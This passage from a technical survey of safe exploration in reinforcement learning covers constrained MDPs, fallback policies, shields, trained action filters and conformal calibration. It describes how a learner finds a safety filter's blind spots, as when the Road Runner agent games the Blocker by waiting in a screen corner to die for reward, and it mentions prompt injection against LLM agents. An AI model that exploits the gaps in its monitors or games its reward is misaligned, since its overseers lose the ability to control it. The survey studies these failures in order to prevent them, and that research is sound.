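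A mentor may be more reliable when demonstrating actions than when supervising an agent. Cohen and Hutter point out that a person may not recognize a complicated sequence of actions as dangerous when a machine proposes it, but would probably never carry out that sequence themselves because it is so complicated. An agent that asks what the mentor would do can benefit from this, but one that acts until someone stops it cannot. However, Cohen and colleagues consider a veto better if the mentor can reliably spot dangerous actions as they arise, because it interferes less with the agent.

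Matching a mediocre mentor is a modest goal. Plaut and colleagues' agents don't learn from rewards, so they can't discover a better policy. Kosoy's agent can surpass its advisor, and Cohen and Hutter's can surpass its mentor. In one of their examples, the mentor flips a fair coin to choose between an action that gives a reward of 1 and another that gives 0.5, and the agent learns to choose the better action more than half the time. Cohen and colleagues know of no guarantee that is stronger than matching the mentor and applies in every computable environment without dooming the agent. They leave finding one as an open problem.

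All these agents also depend on asking at the right moment. Plaut and colleagues' agent must measure perfectly how far a new state is from the ones it has recorded. They compare this to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs, and building one remains a major open problem in machine learning. If the detector mistakes a new danger for a familiar situation, the agent acts without asking. Plaut and colleagues also prove that without the assumption that similar inputs call for similar actions, avoiding catastrophe is impossible even with smooth inputs and a finite VC dimension.

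Finally, the mentor has to answer in the same round the agent asks. A backup driver who is asleep can't do this in a car moving at 100 kilometers an hour. For situations without a mentor, Plaut and colleagues suggest that agents might learn from experiences that are bad but not catastrophic, as someone who has had food poisoning becomes more careful about food. Their model can't represent such experiences because its agent learns only from the mentor's answers.

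## Exploring with a known safe policy to fall back on

When an agent lacks evidence for anything better, it can run a tested policy, such as a factory's existing control program. Unlike a mentor, who may not be available when the agent asks, this policy is always available. If the policy is safer than it needs to be, the agent can use the extra safety margin for trials that it cannot yet certify.

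Most research on this idea uses *constrained MDPs*, in which every action has a cost as well as a reward. If $V_r(\pi)$ is the expected total reward of policy $\pi$ in an episode and $V_c(\pi)$ its expected total cost, the agent's problem is

$$\max_\pi V_r(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad V_c(\pi)\le\tau .$$

A policy is safe if its expected cost is within the limit $\tau$, so even the fallback may sometimes cause harm.

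### Spending slack on trials

Suppose that a cleaning robot's usual route knocks something over in 2 percent of runs, and its owner tolerates 5 percent. A new route might be faster, but for all the robot knows, it could knock something over every time. The fallback then costs 0.02 on average, the limit is 0.05, and a trial may cost up to 1. If the robot tosses a weighted coin before each run and tries the new route with probability $p$, its expected cost is within the limit as long as

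$$(1-p)\cdot 0.02+p\cdot 1\le 0.05,\qquad\text{so}\qquad p\le\frac{0.03}{0.98}\approx 0.031 .$$

The robot can therefore try the new route in only about 3 percent of its runs, so it collects data on that route about 33 times more slowly than if it could try it every time. As evidence comes in, the robot can use the route more often. Once it can show that the route's cost is at most 0.1, it may use the route in 37.5 percent of runs, and once it can show that the cost is at most 0.05, it may use the route in every run.

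This method limits only the average cost across runs. If the new route turns out to be as bad as possible, the robot knocks something over about 50 times in 1,000 runs, 19 on the usual route and 31 in trials. Each trial then has an expected cost 20 times the limit. If every action must be safe, the limit is zero and the fallback has no slack, so $p$ must also be zero and the method allows no exploration.

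Slack can also build up over time if the limit applies to a running total. *Conservative Bandits* (Wu, Shariff and colleagues, 2016) studies a company that wants to try new strategies while keeping its revenue above a fixed baseline at all times. *Conservative Contextual Linear Bandits* (2016) lets the learner's total reward fall below that of its existing strategy by at most a fraction $\alpha$. If the existing strategy earns 1 per round and $\alpha$ is 0.1, the learner can risk one round that earns nothing after nine rounds of the existing strategy. A trial that earns more than 0.9 adds to the slack, so a good new strategy soon creates the slack needed to keep testing it.

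This protection can add only a modest loss. In *Conservative Contextual Combinatorial Cascading Bandit* (2021), the constraint causes extra loss in only a finite number of rounds, so regret still grows at about $\sqrt T$. The extra loss is larger when the allowance is smaller or the baseline earns less. Wu and colleagues proved that their algorithm for random rewards is almost optimal, but the constraint seemed to add more loss when an adversary chose the rewards.

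### Optimism about reward, pessimism about cost

A learner that relies on a coin toss assumes nothing about each new policy except that it might cost 1. A learner that models its environment can do better, because many new policies differ from the fallback in only a few places. *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) uses such a model in an algorithm called OptPess-LP. The agent knows a fallback and its expected cost $c_0$, but not the rewards, the costs or where actions lead. In each episode it does the following.

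1. Estimate all of these from past episodes, with a margin of error that shrinks as data accumulate.
2. Add a margin to every estimated reward (optimism) and to every estimated cost (pessimism).
3. If the fallback's own pessimistic cost is not yet below the midpoint between $c_0$ and $\tau$, run the fallback.
4. Otherwise, consider all policies whose pessimistic cost is within the limit, and run the one with the highest optimistic reward.

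In the cleaning example the midpoint is 0.035. Until the estimates are that accurate, the robot keeps to its usual route and learns about the places on it. It can then certify policies that leave the route rarely enough, and the data they collect from new places lets it certify policies that leave it more often. The optimistic reward draws the robot toward places where it has little data, which pessimism alone would give it no reason to visit. The reward margin includes a term proportional to $1/(\tau-c_0)$, so a fallback with little slack needs much stronger optimism.

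With probability at least $1-\delta$, every policy that OptPess-LP runs has an expected cost within the limit. For $K$ episodes of $H$ steps, with $S$ states and $A$ actions, the part of the regret bound that grows with $K$ is

$$\frac{H^3}{\tau-c_0}\sqrt{S^3AK},$$

up to logarithmic factors. Algorithms that allow total violations to grow as $\sqrt K$ have a similar bound with $H^2$ in place of $H^3/(\tau-c_0)$. Take a task with 5 steps, 21 states and 4 actions, the size of the one that illustrated SABRE's overhead. With a slack of 0.03, the bound for OptPess-LP falls below the maximum possible regret only after about 26 billion episodes, compared with about 930,000 for the algorithms that allow violations. These are upper bounds, so the real difference may be much smaller.

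Liu and colleagues also consider an agent that knows a strictly safe policy exists and how far below the safety limit it stays, but doesn't know the policy itself. Their second algorithm keeps the total violation below a constant, however long the agent runs. Episodes below the limit can offset episodes above it, which weakens the guarantee. The constant grows with the inverse square of the slack and is around $10^{11}$ in the same example.

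### When safe exploration costs almost nothing

Huang, Yang and Liang (2022) give a much more encouraging answer in *Safe Exploration Incurs Nearly No Additional Sample Complexity for Reward-Free RL*. In reward-free reinforcement learning, the agent first explores without any reward, then receives a reward function and must produce a good policy without further data. To be ready for any reward function, the agent must learn about the whole environment, including places the fallback policy never visits.

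Their algorithm, SWEET, keeps an upper bound $U(\pi)$ on its model's error for any policy $\pi$. Like OptPess-LP, it runs the fallback until the model is accurate enough for that policy. It then repeatedly runs the policy with the largest $U(\pi)$ among those whose estimated cost plus $U(\pi)$ is within the limit, and stops when this largest $U(\pi)$ is small.

The agent must then be able to predict the results of policies it was never allowed to run. An unsafe policy may become acceptable when the agent mixes it with a safe one and follows the unsafe policy in only a share $\gamma$ of episodes. SWEET's $U$ is concave, so the mixture's uncertainty is at least $\gamma$ times that of the unsafe policy. If the uncertainty of every acceptable mixture is below 0.001 and $\gamma$ is 5 percent, the uncertainty of the unsafe policy is below 0.02. The agent can therefore learn about the unsafe policy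 by running the mixture, but it has to measure the mixture more accurately.

Let $\kappa$ be the fallback's slack and $\rho$ the largest slack that any policy has. If only exploration has to be safe, the number of episodes SWEET needs for accuracy $\epsilon$ in a finite MDP is at most about

$$\frac{HS^2A}{\rho^2}\left(\frac1{\epsilon^2}+\frac1{\kappa^2}\right).$$

The best bound without any safety limit is $HS^2A/\epsilon^2$. The cost of safety therefore disappears, up to constant factors, under these conditions:

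- the agent knows a fallback with slack $\kappa$, and $\epsilon$ is small compared with $\kappa$;
- the agent knows what every action costs, and only has to learn where actions lead;
- the limit applies to expected cost;
- some policy has so much slack that $\rho$ counts as a constant.

The last condition matters most. Costs are never negative, so no policy can have more slack than the limit. With a limit of 0.05, $\rho$ is at most 0.05 and the factor $1/\rho^2$ is at least 400. If the final policy must also satisfy the same limit, the term in $1/\epsilon^2$ gains another factor of $1/\rho^2$, for a combined factor of at least 160,000. "Nearly no additional" therefore describes how the number of episodes grows with $\epsilon$, $S$, $A$ and $H$, and a designer with a strict limit may still need vastly more episodes.

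Huang and colleagues also have a version for environments with too many states to list, whose transitions depend on a few hidden features. It takes a random action at two steps of each episode with probability $\kappa/6$, which uses up some of the slack. Its bound contains $1/(\kappa^2\rho^2\epsilon^2)$, so a small slack also increases the main term. When $\kappa=0.03$, the $1/\kappa^2$ factor is about 1,100.

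### What a strictly safe final policy costs

Part of this overhead comes from requiring the learner's final policy to meet the limit exactly, not from safety during learning. Vaswani, Yang and Szepesvári (2022), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained MDPs*, measured this part separately. Under *relaxed feasibility*, the final policy may exceed the limit by up to $\epsilon$, while under *strict feasibility* it may not exceed the limit at all. In both cases, its reward must be within $\epsilon$ of the best safe policy's.

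Their learner has a simulator that returns a sample outcome for any action in any state. It builds a model from these samples and finds a policy by solving a series of ordinary MDPs, in which the reward includes the safety measure with an adjustable weight. If $H$ is the effective length of the task ($1/(1-\gamma)$ for a discount factor $\gamma$), the numbers of samples needed, up to logarithmic factors, are

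$$\text{relaxed: }\frac{SAH^3}{\epsilon^2},\qquad\qquad \text{strict: }\frac{SAH^5}{\epsilon^2\rho^2}.$$

The first bound is the same as for an MDP without constraints. Vaswani and colleagues proved a matching lower bound for the second, so no algorithm can avoid the extra factor of $H^2/\rho^2$. If $H$ is 10 and the largest slack is 0.5, or 5 percent of the maximum total, the strict version requires 400 times as many samples.

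The factor comes from the safety margin. To be sure of meeting the true limit, the learner plans for a limit that is tighter by some amount $m$. It can meet the tighter limit by mixing the best policy with the safest one, using the safest about $m/\rho$ of the time. Each use of the safest policy may lose up to $H$ in reward, so the mixture loses up to about $mH/\rho$ on average. Keeping this loss below $\epsilon$ requires an $m$ of at most about $\epsilon\rho/H$, and the learner must estimate costs to that accuracy. The number of samples grows with the inverse square of the accuracy, which gives the factor of $H^2/\rho^2$.

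None of this makes learning itself safe, because the learner can freely query the simulator about disastrous actions. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs* (2026) obtains the same two rates for an agent that must act in the environment to get data. It derives them from bounds on total regret and total violation, so the agent may exceed the limit while it learns. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Average-Reward MDPs* (2025) also tightens the limit for tasks that never end, and its strict bound again contains $1/\rho^2$.

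### Replacing a poor fallback with a better one

In Huang and colleagues' bounds for finite MDPs, the fallback's slack $\kappa$ affects only a term that doesn't grow as $\epsilon$ shrinks. Zuo and Stradi (2026) prove a similar result for regret in *Toward Optimal Regret in Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints*. In their setting, an adversary may change the losses (negative rewards) in every episode, while costs come from a fixed distribution. With high probability, the expected cost must stay within the limit in every episode.

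The basic method uses a weighted coin to choose between policies, as in the cleaning example. An existing algorithm, S-OPS, selects a promising policy, computes an upper bound on its cost, and uses that bound to decide how to mix it with the fallback. Zuo and Stradi prove that the algorithm's regret over $T$ episodes grows as $\sqrt T/\kappa$, where $\kappa$ is the fallback's slack. The earlier analysis gave $\sqrt T/\kappa^2$ for $\kappa$ below 1. But a fallback with very little slack still adds to the agent's regret in every episode, even when much safer policies exist.

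Their own algorithm, MA-OPS, therefore starts by searching for a better fallback. It keeps an optimistic estimate of $\rho$ and a pessimistic estimate of the slack of the policy it is testing, and mixes that policy with the original fallback to stay within the limit. It stops when the pessimistic estimate is at least half the optimistic one, which guarantees a new fallback with a slack of at least $\rho/2$. S-OPS then runs with the new fallback. The total regret is about

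$$\frac{\sqrt T}{\rho}+\frac1{\kappa\rho}.$$

With a million episodes, $\kappa=0.01$ and $\rho=0.05$, this is 22,000, compared with 100,000 when using the original fallback throughout. Both figures omit constants, logarithmic factors and the size of the MDP.

Zuo and Stradi also prove that no algorithm with this guarantee can improve on either term. For the second term, suppose there are two attractive untested actions. One has slack $\rho$ and the other breaks the limit, but the agent doesn't know which is which. A policy that is safe in both cases can take these actions with a probability of only about $\kappa/\rho$, or one time in five here. If their costs differ by about $\rho$, each trial gives evidence proportional to $\rho^2$. The agent therefore gains evidence at a rate of $\kappa\rho$ per episode and needs about $1/(\kappa\rho)$ episodes, or 2,000, to tell the actions apart. The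 paper's contribution is theoretical, but this argument shows that the delay in the cleaning example comes from the safety guarantee and not only from tossing coins.

### When safe actions cannot supply the evidence

Slack helps only if the trials it pays for are informative. *Online Learning with Unknown Constraints* gives a general measure of this for problems in which every single action must satisfy an unknown constraint. In each round, an ordinary learner recommends an action that might be safe, and a conversion rule replaces it with one that certainly is, up to a small probability of error. The paper's measure is

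$$V_\lambda=\big(\text{extra loss from the replacement}\big)-\lambda\,\big(\text{remaining disagreement about its safety value}\big).$$

The extra loss is the worst case over the losses that could occur. The disagreement is how much the remaining candidate constraint functions differ in the value they give the replacement, so it indicates how informative a measurement there would be. $\lambda$ is the amount of reward the learner will give up for a unit of information. If some conversion rule keeps the sum of $V_\lambda$ small at a moderate $\lambda$, regret is small too. If for some $\lambda$ the average of $V_\lambda$ stays above zero in the long run under every conversion rule, then every safe algorithm's regret grows in proportion to $T$. This necessity result is asymptotic and doesn't give the number of rounds a particular problem needs.

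Both outcomes occur with linear constraints. Suppose an action is a vector $a$ in $d$ dimensions, it is safe if $f\cdot a\le b$ for an unknown vector $f$, and all actions of length up to $b$ are safe. The learner can shrink any recommended action toward zero until it can certify it. The shrunken action points in the same direction, so a noisy measurement of its safety also gives information about the original. Regret is then about $d\sqrt T/b$, with $b$ acting as the slack. But if $b$ is zero and the only action known to be safe is to do nothing, the measurement does not depend on $f$, so the learner can never do anything else.

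Unlike the weighted coin, this method protects every action, because slightly reducing an unsafe action can make it safe. If the owner of the hallway robot forbids all falls, the robot can't take a hundredth of a step onto the staircase.

*When Can Safe Controllers Adapt?* (Saligrama, 2026) studies slack that is never regained once lost. Some actions are safe only if a certain possibility is false, and Saligrama calls the first such action *commitment*. The controller needs evidence to justify that action before taking it, because the action's own result comes too late. The controller may adapt in any way, but its probability of any safety violation must be tiny in every environment that was plausible at the start.

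In the main example, a controller runs a device that is either healthy or worn. Each command has a strength $u$ of at most 1 and earns a reward of $u$. On a worn device, the command uses up $\theta u^2$ of a fixed heat reserve $d_0$, while a healthy device doesn't heat up. After each command, the controller sees a noisy reading with mean $\theta u$ if the device is worn and zero if it is healthy. Suppose $\theta$, $d_0$ and the noise variance are all 1 and the run lasts 10,000 rounds. A controller that knows the device is healthy earns 10,000. A controller that must allow for a worn device can earn at most 100, by spreading the reserve evenly over all the rounds.

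Gentle commands don't let the controller find out which device it has. A command of strength $u$ yields evidence in proportion to $u^2$, and it uses up the reserve in proportion to $u^2$ too. However the controller divides the reserve, it can gather at most

$$\frac{\theta d_0}{2\sigma^2}=0.5$$

units of evidence before commitment. (Saligrama measures evidence by the expected logarithm of how much more probable the readings are on a healthy device than on a worn one.) If the permitted risk is $1/T^2$, or one in 100 million, reliable commitment takes about $2\ln T=18.4$ units. A longer run raises the requirement but not the supply. Saligrama's theorem then implies that on a healthy device, every safe controller loses at least about 3,000 of the 10,000 in expectation, and the loss grows in proportion to $T$.

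In constrained MDPs, by contrast, each episode comes with fresh slack, so an agent that can try something in 3 percent of episodes eventually collects any amount of evidence, whereas the owner of the device has only one reserve to use up. Saligrama also proves a positive result for safe experiments that the controller can repeat, that remain informative, and that return the system to a state from which it can continue. In a braking example, braking as hard as possible is both safe and informative, and regret grows only as $\sqrt{T\log T}$. The negative theorem does not cover a limit on cumulative violations, because such a limit lets the controller run trials that a strict limit forbids.

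### Handing over in the middle of an episode

Choosing a policy with a weighted coin commits the agent to that policy for a whole episode. SOOPER, the algorithm in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, instead decides at every step whether the fallback should take over. It adds the cost so far to a pessimistic estimate of the cost of taking the proposed action and following the fallback from then on. If the sum is below the budget, the agent takes the action; otherwise, the fallback takes over. For example, if the budget is 10 and the agent has already incurred a cost of 6, it can take an action with an estimated further cost of 3, but not one with an estimate of 5. Because the agent can abandon a new policy partway through an episode, it doesn't have to budget for the worst that policy could do in a full episode.

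The agent tries out new behavior in a learned model. An episode there ends as soon as the fallback would take over, and the agent receives a cautious estimate of the reward the fallback would still have collected. The agent gets more reward by finding routes that outperform the fallback without triggering it. A bonus for visiting uncertain places encourages it to collect the data that would let it rely on the fallback less.

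The theory assumes that the fallback policy keeps expected cost within the budget under every model that is plausible at the start, that the noise is Gaussian, and that the designer knows how smooth the environment is. Under these assumptions, with probability at least $1-\delta$, expected cost stays within the budget in all $N$ episodes and regret is at most of order $\Gamma^{7/2}\sqrt N$. Here $\Gamma$, which grows with $N$, measures how much there is to learn about the environment. Ignoring constants, the bound is useful only if $\Gamma$ is smaller than about $N^{1/7}$, which is about 7 for a million episodes.

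The experiments are more persuasive than the bound. On five simulated tasks, the fallback came from a simulator whose physics differed from the test environment's. SOOPER stayed within the limit on all five and earned at least as much reward as every other method that did so. The researchers also trained it on a real remote-controlled race car that had to reach a goal behind three tires. Over five repetitions, it ended with about twice the fallback's reward and kept to the safety constraint throughout training. A group of neural networks estimated the uncertainty in these tests. The proof requires those estimates to be accurate, which the experiments support but don't guarantee.

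### Moving away from the fallback in small steps

The algorithm of Chen and colleagues, which learns from human judgments of whole trajectories, never returns to its starting policy, and each update may use up at most half of the remaining slack. The algorithm needs very accurate estimates of the slack because its penalty for approaching a limit divides by the slack, so a small error matters more as the policy gets closer to the limit. For a final accuracy of $\epsilon$, it has to estimate the slack to within about $\epsilon^2$, which is much of the reason it needs so many human judgments. It also needs about $\epsilon^{-6}+d^3\epsilon^{-5}$ trajectories for a policy with $d$ parameters, or about $10^{11}$ with $\epsilon=0.1$ and 100 parameters, ignoring constants and logarithms.

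The experiments used far less data, and the algorithm broke no limits in them. The standard method adjusts its penalty after each violation, and on the synthetic task about two thirds of its successive policies broke a limit. For the language-model test, Chen and colleagues adjusted eight parameters of a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, and used simulated evaluators in place of people. Their algorithm raised the helpfulness score from 2.39 to 2.74. The standard method reached 2.94, but 43.5 percent of its policies were over the limit. Its policies that met the limit still averaged 2.86, so the cautious algorithm scored lower partly because its small steps left some permissible reward uncollected, and not only because it obeyed the limit.

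## Blocking unsafe actions with trained and computed filters

The methods described so far build caution into the learning algorithm. Another option is to leave the learner unchanged and place a filter between it and the environment. The filter accepts or blocks each action the learner proposes, and a safe action replaces any it blocks. One filter can protect many different learners, but it needs its own source of knowledge about danger. Of two designs from 2017, one gets that knowledge by imitating a person and the other by calculating from a model of the environment.

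### A filter trained on a person's interventions

In *Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017), a person watched agents learn to play Atari video games. For the first 4.5 hours, the game ran slowly enough for the person to judge every proposed action. If an action was about to cause a catastrophe, the person substituted a safe one and the agent received a penalty. The researchers then trained a neural network, the Blocker, to imitate the person's decisions. They set its threshold to catch every known catastrophe, accepting some false alarms. The Blocker then permanently replaced the person, and the game ran at full speed for another 12 to 24 hours.

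An Atari agent's death does no real harm, so the researchers treated certain outcomes as catastrophes. They chose outcomes that a last-moment change of action could prevent, so the person overseeing the agent needed no skill at the game.

| Game | What counts as a catastrophe | No oversight | With the Blocker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | The paddle goes near the bottom of the screen | More than 10,000 | 0 |
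| Space Invaders | The agent shoots its own barriers | More than 10,000 | 0 |
| Road Runner | The agent loses a life on level 1 | More than 10,000 (0.005 per frame) | 0.0001 per frame |

The agents in Pong and Space Invaders still learned to play well. In Road Runner the death rate fell by a factor of 50, but one death per 10,000 frames adds up to 1,000 deaths in 10 million frames.

An agent that received large penalties for catastrophes, but was not blocked from causing them, never stopped causing them. In Pong, this seems to happen because the agent forgets. Once it avoids the bottom of the screen, it gets no new examples of what happens there, and further training overwrites what it learned. Even after an agent had mastered the game, its probability of choosing a catastrophic action kept varying between one in a billion and three in ten, so the Blocker has to stay in place permanently.

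An early version of the Road Runner Blocker failed after 16 million frames. The agent can earn more points by dying at the right moment and repeating level 1 than by playing level 2. The Blocker prevented the usual way of doing this, but the agent learned to run along the top of the screen to the right-hand corner and wait there for the coyote to kill it. The Blocker presumably allowed this because the position looked unlike the others. The death rate rose almost to that of an agent without oversight. The researchers spent 20 minutes correcting labels in the 20,000 training frames and retrained the Blocker, which cut the average death rate from 0.002 to 0.0001 per frame.

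Saunders and colleagues also estimated how much human time such training takes:

$$\text{time} = (\text{time per label})\times(\text{observations per catastrophe})\times(\text{catastrophes needed}).$$

In Pong, each label took 0.8 seconds, one observation in 166 was a catastrophe, and the Blocker needed 120 catastrophes, which comes to 4.4 hours of labeling. An agent that had already learned to avoid the zone attempted a catastrophe only about once in 100,000 observations, so collecting 120 examples from it would take 110 days. The filter therefore takes longer to train when the agent behaves more safely. In Montezuma's Revenge, where the agent may need 100 million frames to reach all the dangerous ledges, labeling would take an estimated year or more.

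Training a Blocker still takes much less human time than watching the agent indefinitely. In a shorter version of *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2018) report that labeling 40,000 frames of Space Invaders took four hours. At that rate, watching all 5 million frames of training would take 500 hours, although the paper gives a figure of 125. Robotics researchers are still trying to reduce this labor. In *UniIntervene++* (2026), an intervention agent trained alongside the robot's policy learns when to step in, what to do and when to hand back control, while a person remains ready to take over.

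### Computing the filter from a model

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) compute their filter, which they call a *shield*, from a safety rule and a rough model of the environment instead of training it on examples.

In one example, a controller must learn to keep a hot-water tank's energy use low without knowing how energy use depends on the water level. The tank holds 100 liters and must never overflow or run dry. Up to 1 liter per second flows out. When the valve is open, between 1 and 2 liters per second flow in. To limit wear, the valve must stay in each new position for at least three seconds.

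Opening the valve at 94 liters breaks no rule immediately, but up to 6 liters can flow in over the next three seconds, filling the tank if no water flows out. The shield therefore forbids opening the valve above 93 liters. It also keeps the valve open until the level reaches 4 liters, because once the valve closes, the tank could lose up to 3 liters before it can reopen.

To find such limits automatically, the method treats safety as a game between the controller and the environment.

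1. An engineer writes the safety rule in temporal logic, a formal language for statements such as "the tank never overflows" or "after closing, the valve stays closed for two more steps".
2. The engineer also writes a model that lists everything the environment might do, without probabilities.
3. An algorithm finds the *winning region*, the set of states from which the controller can obey the rule forever, whatever the environment does within the model.
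4. The shield permits an action only if every outcome the model allows is in the winning region.

If the system starts in the winning region, it can never leave, because every permitted action keeps it there. It can't get stuck, because each state in the region has at least one permitted action. Alshiekh and colleagues also prove that the shield blocks an action only if, in some environment that fits the model, a violation would then be possible whatever the learner did next. This is certification in the same sense as in the earlier sections, except that an engineer's model, rather than data, determines which possibilities remain.

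The researchers tested shields on two grid worlds, a simulated car, the submarine game Seaquest and the water tank. Computing the shield took two seconds or less in the grid worlds, the car task and the tank. The shielded learners broke no safety rules, performed at least as well as unshielded ones, and often learned faster because they wasted no time on crashes.

The shield's guarantee depends on the model being accurate. If the pipe delivers 3 liters per second, the shield still lets the controller open the valve at 93 liters, and the tank overflows. The construction also counts any observation that contradicts the model as a win for the controller, because the proof covers only environments that fit the model. After such an observation, the shield permits every action, even though the contradiction is a reason for more caution.

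### Shields for partly known environments

Recent methods are designed to reduce what the engineer has to know. *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives strict guarantees on the probability of reaching an unsafe state during and after learning, but its method still requires a known model of the dynamics that affect safety.

In *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026) estimate the model from samples. They compute an interval for the probability of every outcome of each action in each state, with 95 percent confidence that all the intervals are correct at once. The shield enforces the safety limit under the worst probabilities within these intervals. In tests on two variants of each of three simulated environments, with 10 to 20,000 samples per action and state, these shields met the limit. A shield built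 from the best single estimates of the probabilities earned high rewards but often broke the limit when samples were few.

With too few samples, the intervals were sometimes so wide that no policy could meet the limit in the worst case, and the researchers could not build a shield. More samples brought the reward close to that of a shield with a perfect model. But the samples came from a simulator that could try any action in any state, and the shield protects only the later learner, not this sampling.

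*Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues, 2026) addresses that problem. Its agent knows which outcomes are possible but not how likely they are, and it updates its shield every 1,000 episodes from its own experience. The central difficulty of learning by refusal is that a cautious shield blocks actions the agent has hardly tried, so the agent never collects the data that could show they are safe. Brorholt and colleagues therefore let the agent ignore the shield on 5 percent of steps and choose at random among all actions. This lets the agent collect the missing data, but it gives up the safety guarantee on those steps.

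In one of their environments, an agent must collect rewards near a gravity well without falling in. An unshielded learner's final policy earned 30.35 and was unsafe in 99.2 percent of episodes. With the adaptive shield, the policy earned 8.27 and was unsafe in 3.9 percent. With a shield computed from the true model, it earned 19.86 and was unsafe in 4.5 percent. More than half of the reward that the adaptive agent gave up was therefore due to its poor knowledge of the environment rather than to the safety limit.

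A shield's effect on safety also depends on how far ahead it looks. In another task, the agent chooses between a safe road and a higher-reward road with a small risk at each of 100 steps. A shield that looked ahead 75 steps or fewer let the agent take the risky road, where 40.1 percent of episodes ended badly. With a look-ahead of 100 steps, the agent took the safe road every time.

Other designs replace the model with a learned estimate of future danger. In *ProSh* (2025), the formal guarantee depends on the accuracy of that estimate, and the theory focuses on deterministic environments. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* (Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues, 2026) estimates the probability that a whole sequence of actions will finish safely. On simulated navigation tasks, training was considerably safer than with a filter that checked one step at a time, and performance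 was about the same. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents a software library that connects shield computation to standard reinforcement learning tools, a step that used to require expertise in formal methods.

The same idea now applies to language-model agents, which act by calling software tools. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025) checks each proposed call against rules about call order, and *MENTOR* (2026) checks calls against a procedural manual. *LEANGUARD* (2026) uses policies written in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. In tests with five models on a customer-service benchmark, unguarded agents made at least 33 forbidden calls, and guarded agents made none. Task success did not change significantly when the filter told the agent which rule it had broken. On another benchmark, *LEANGUARD* reduced the success rate of direct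 prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions for the agent, from 57.9 to 5.9 percent. These filters enforce the written policy exactly, but someone still has to write a policy that covers the real dangers.

### How a learner finds the filter's mistakes

For many dangers, nobody can write down a rule or a model, so a trained filter like the Blocker may be the only option. Its designers can measure its error rate on held-out examples, but even a very low error rate does not certify safety.

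Suppose a filter misses only one of 10,000 dangerous actions in a test, an error rate of 0.01 percent. A learner then trains behind this filter and receives a penalty whenever it tries one of the 9,999 actions the filter recognizes, so it gradually stops trying them. If the learner tries the remaining action and earns a reward, it repeats that action. Before long, almost every dangerous action it proposes is the one the filter misses, so the unchanged filter now has an error rate close to 100 percent on the dangerous actions the learner proposes.

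An average error rate depends on the distribution of inputs, and here the learner changes that distribution. The Road Runner agent changed it when it discovered the corner of the screen. A certificate covers each input separately, so it remains valid wherever the learner goes. SABRE's certified policies therefore stay safe as its behavior changes, provided its assumptions hold.

A trained filter can still work despite the shift. The Pong Blocker also stopped every catastrophe by agents it had not trained with, including one that had learned to seek out the forbidden zone. In Pong, the danger depends on little more than the height of the paddle, and a small network can apparently learn this rule for every situation in the game. But the Blocker's success with the agents tested doesn't prove that it would work with others.

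*What Can Be Enforced?* (2026) argues that error rates measured without a filter in place may not be enough to determine how safe and useful a language-model agent can be with one.

Saunders and colleagues suggest bringing the person back whenever the agent approaches unfamiliar situations. That requires a reliable detector of such situations. Agents with mentors need one too, but nobody has built one yet.

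### Setting a threshold from dangerous examples

*Conformal calibration* gives a trained filter a proven error rate, under one assumption about future cases. *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction* (Luo, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) applies it to warning systems, such as one that alerts a driver to a likely collision. The method works the same way for a filter that blocks actions.

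Suppose a model gives each proposed action a safety score, which may be inaccurate. The designer collects $M$ actions known to be dangerous, finds the highest score among them, and blocks every action that scores no higher. A new dangerous action gets through only if it scores higher than all $M$ examples. If the new action is *exchangeable* with the examples, meaning that every ordering of the $M+1$ cases is equally likely, it has at most one chance in $M+1$ of coming out on top. To keep the expected share of missed dangers at or below $\epsilon$, the designer therefore needs

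$$\frac{1}{M+1}\le\epsilon,\qquad\text{so}\qquad M\ge\frac1\epsilon-1.$$

A limit of 5 percent requires 19 dangerous examples, a limit of 1 percent requires 99, and a limit of 0.1 percent requires 999. The algorithm of Luo and colleagues has a small extra allowance, so it needs at least 100 for the 1 percent limit. With more examples, the designer can lower the threshold and block fewer safe actions. Under the 1 percent limit, 199 examples allow the second-highest score as the threshold, since a new case has at most 2 chances in 200 of scoring above it.

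With fewer examples, the filter can meet the limit only by sometimes blocking indiscriminately. Luo and colleagues prove that, with $M$ examples and a limit of $\epsilon$, any method that uses only the ranking of the scores has a false-alarm rate of at least $1-(M+1)\epsilon$. With 50 examples and a 1 percent limit, this minimum is 49 percent.

The limit on the share of missed dangers holds however bad the safety score is. A useless score only causes more false alarms, because some dangerous example will score high and the filter will block nearly everything that scores lower. In most of the paper's experiments, about 50 unsafe examples were enough. On real driving data, the share of missed dangers stayed within the limit, and in many setups fewer than 1 percent of safe situations triggered a warning.

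The guarantee holds on average over possible calibration samples, so a particular filter may miss more than 1 percent of dangerous actions. If the 99 examples are independent, the chance of this is $0.99^{99}$, or 37 percent. Reducing that chance to 5 percent takes 299 examples. The 1 percent limit is also per dangerous action, so if a learner proposes 1,000 of them, up to ten will get through on average.

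Failures may also be correlated. Luo and colleagues point out that this matters little to a driver who will face at most one collision, but a company with a large fleet could have many warnings fail at once. A learner is more like the fleet, since it may repeat whichever mistake earns reward.

Exchangeability is the assumption that a learner is most likely to violate. The 120 catastrophes in the Pong experiment would have been enough to guarantee a 1 percent limit, but only for the kinds of catastrophe that an untrained agent attempts. A similar set of early Road Runner deaths would have given no guarantee about the corner that the agent found 16 million frames later. Luo and colleagues suggest collecting a new calibration set when conditions change, which they consider practical because the set is small. But dangerous proposals become rare as the agent improves. At the later Pong rate of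 one in 100,000 observations, with 0.8 seconds per label, a person would need about 92 days of nonstop labeling to find 99 new examples.

### Checking before an irreversible action

*SafeCommit* (Akewar and Ranjan, 2026) combines calibration with a rule that the agent acts only when the action is safe under every remaining possibility. Its filter is for language-model agents that rely on stored memories, which may be out of date or planted by an attacker.

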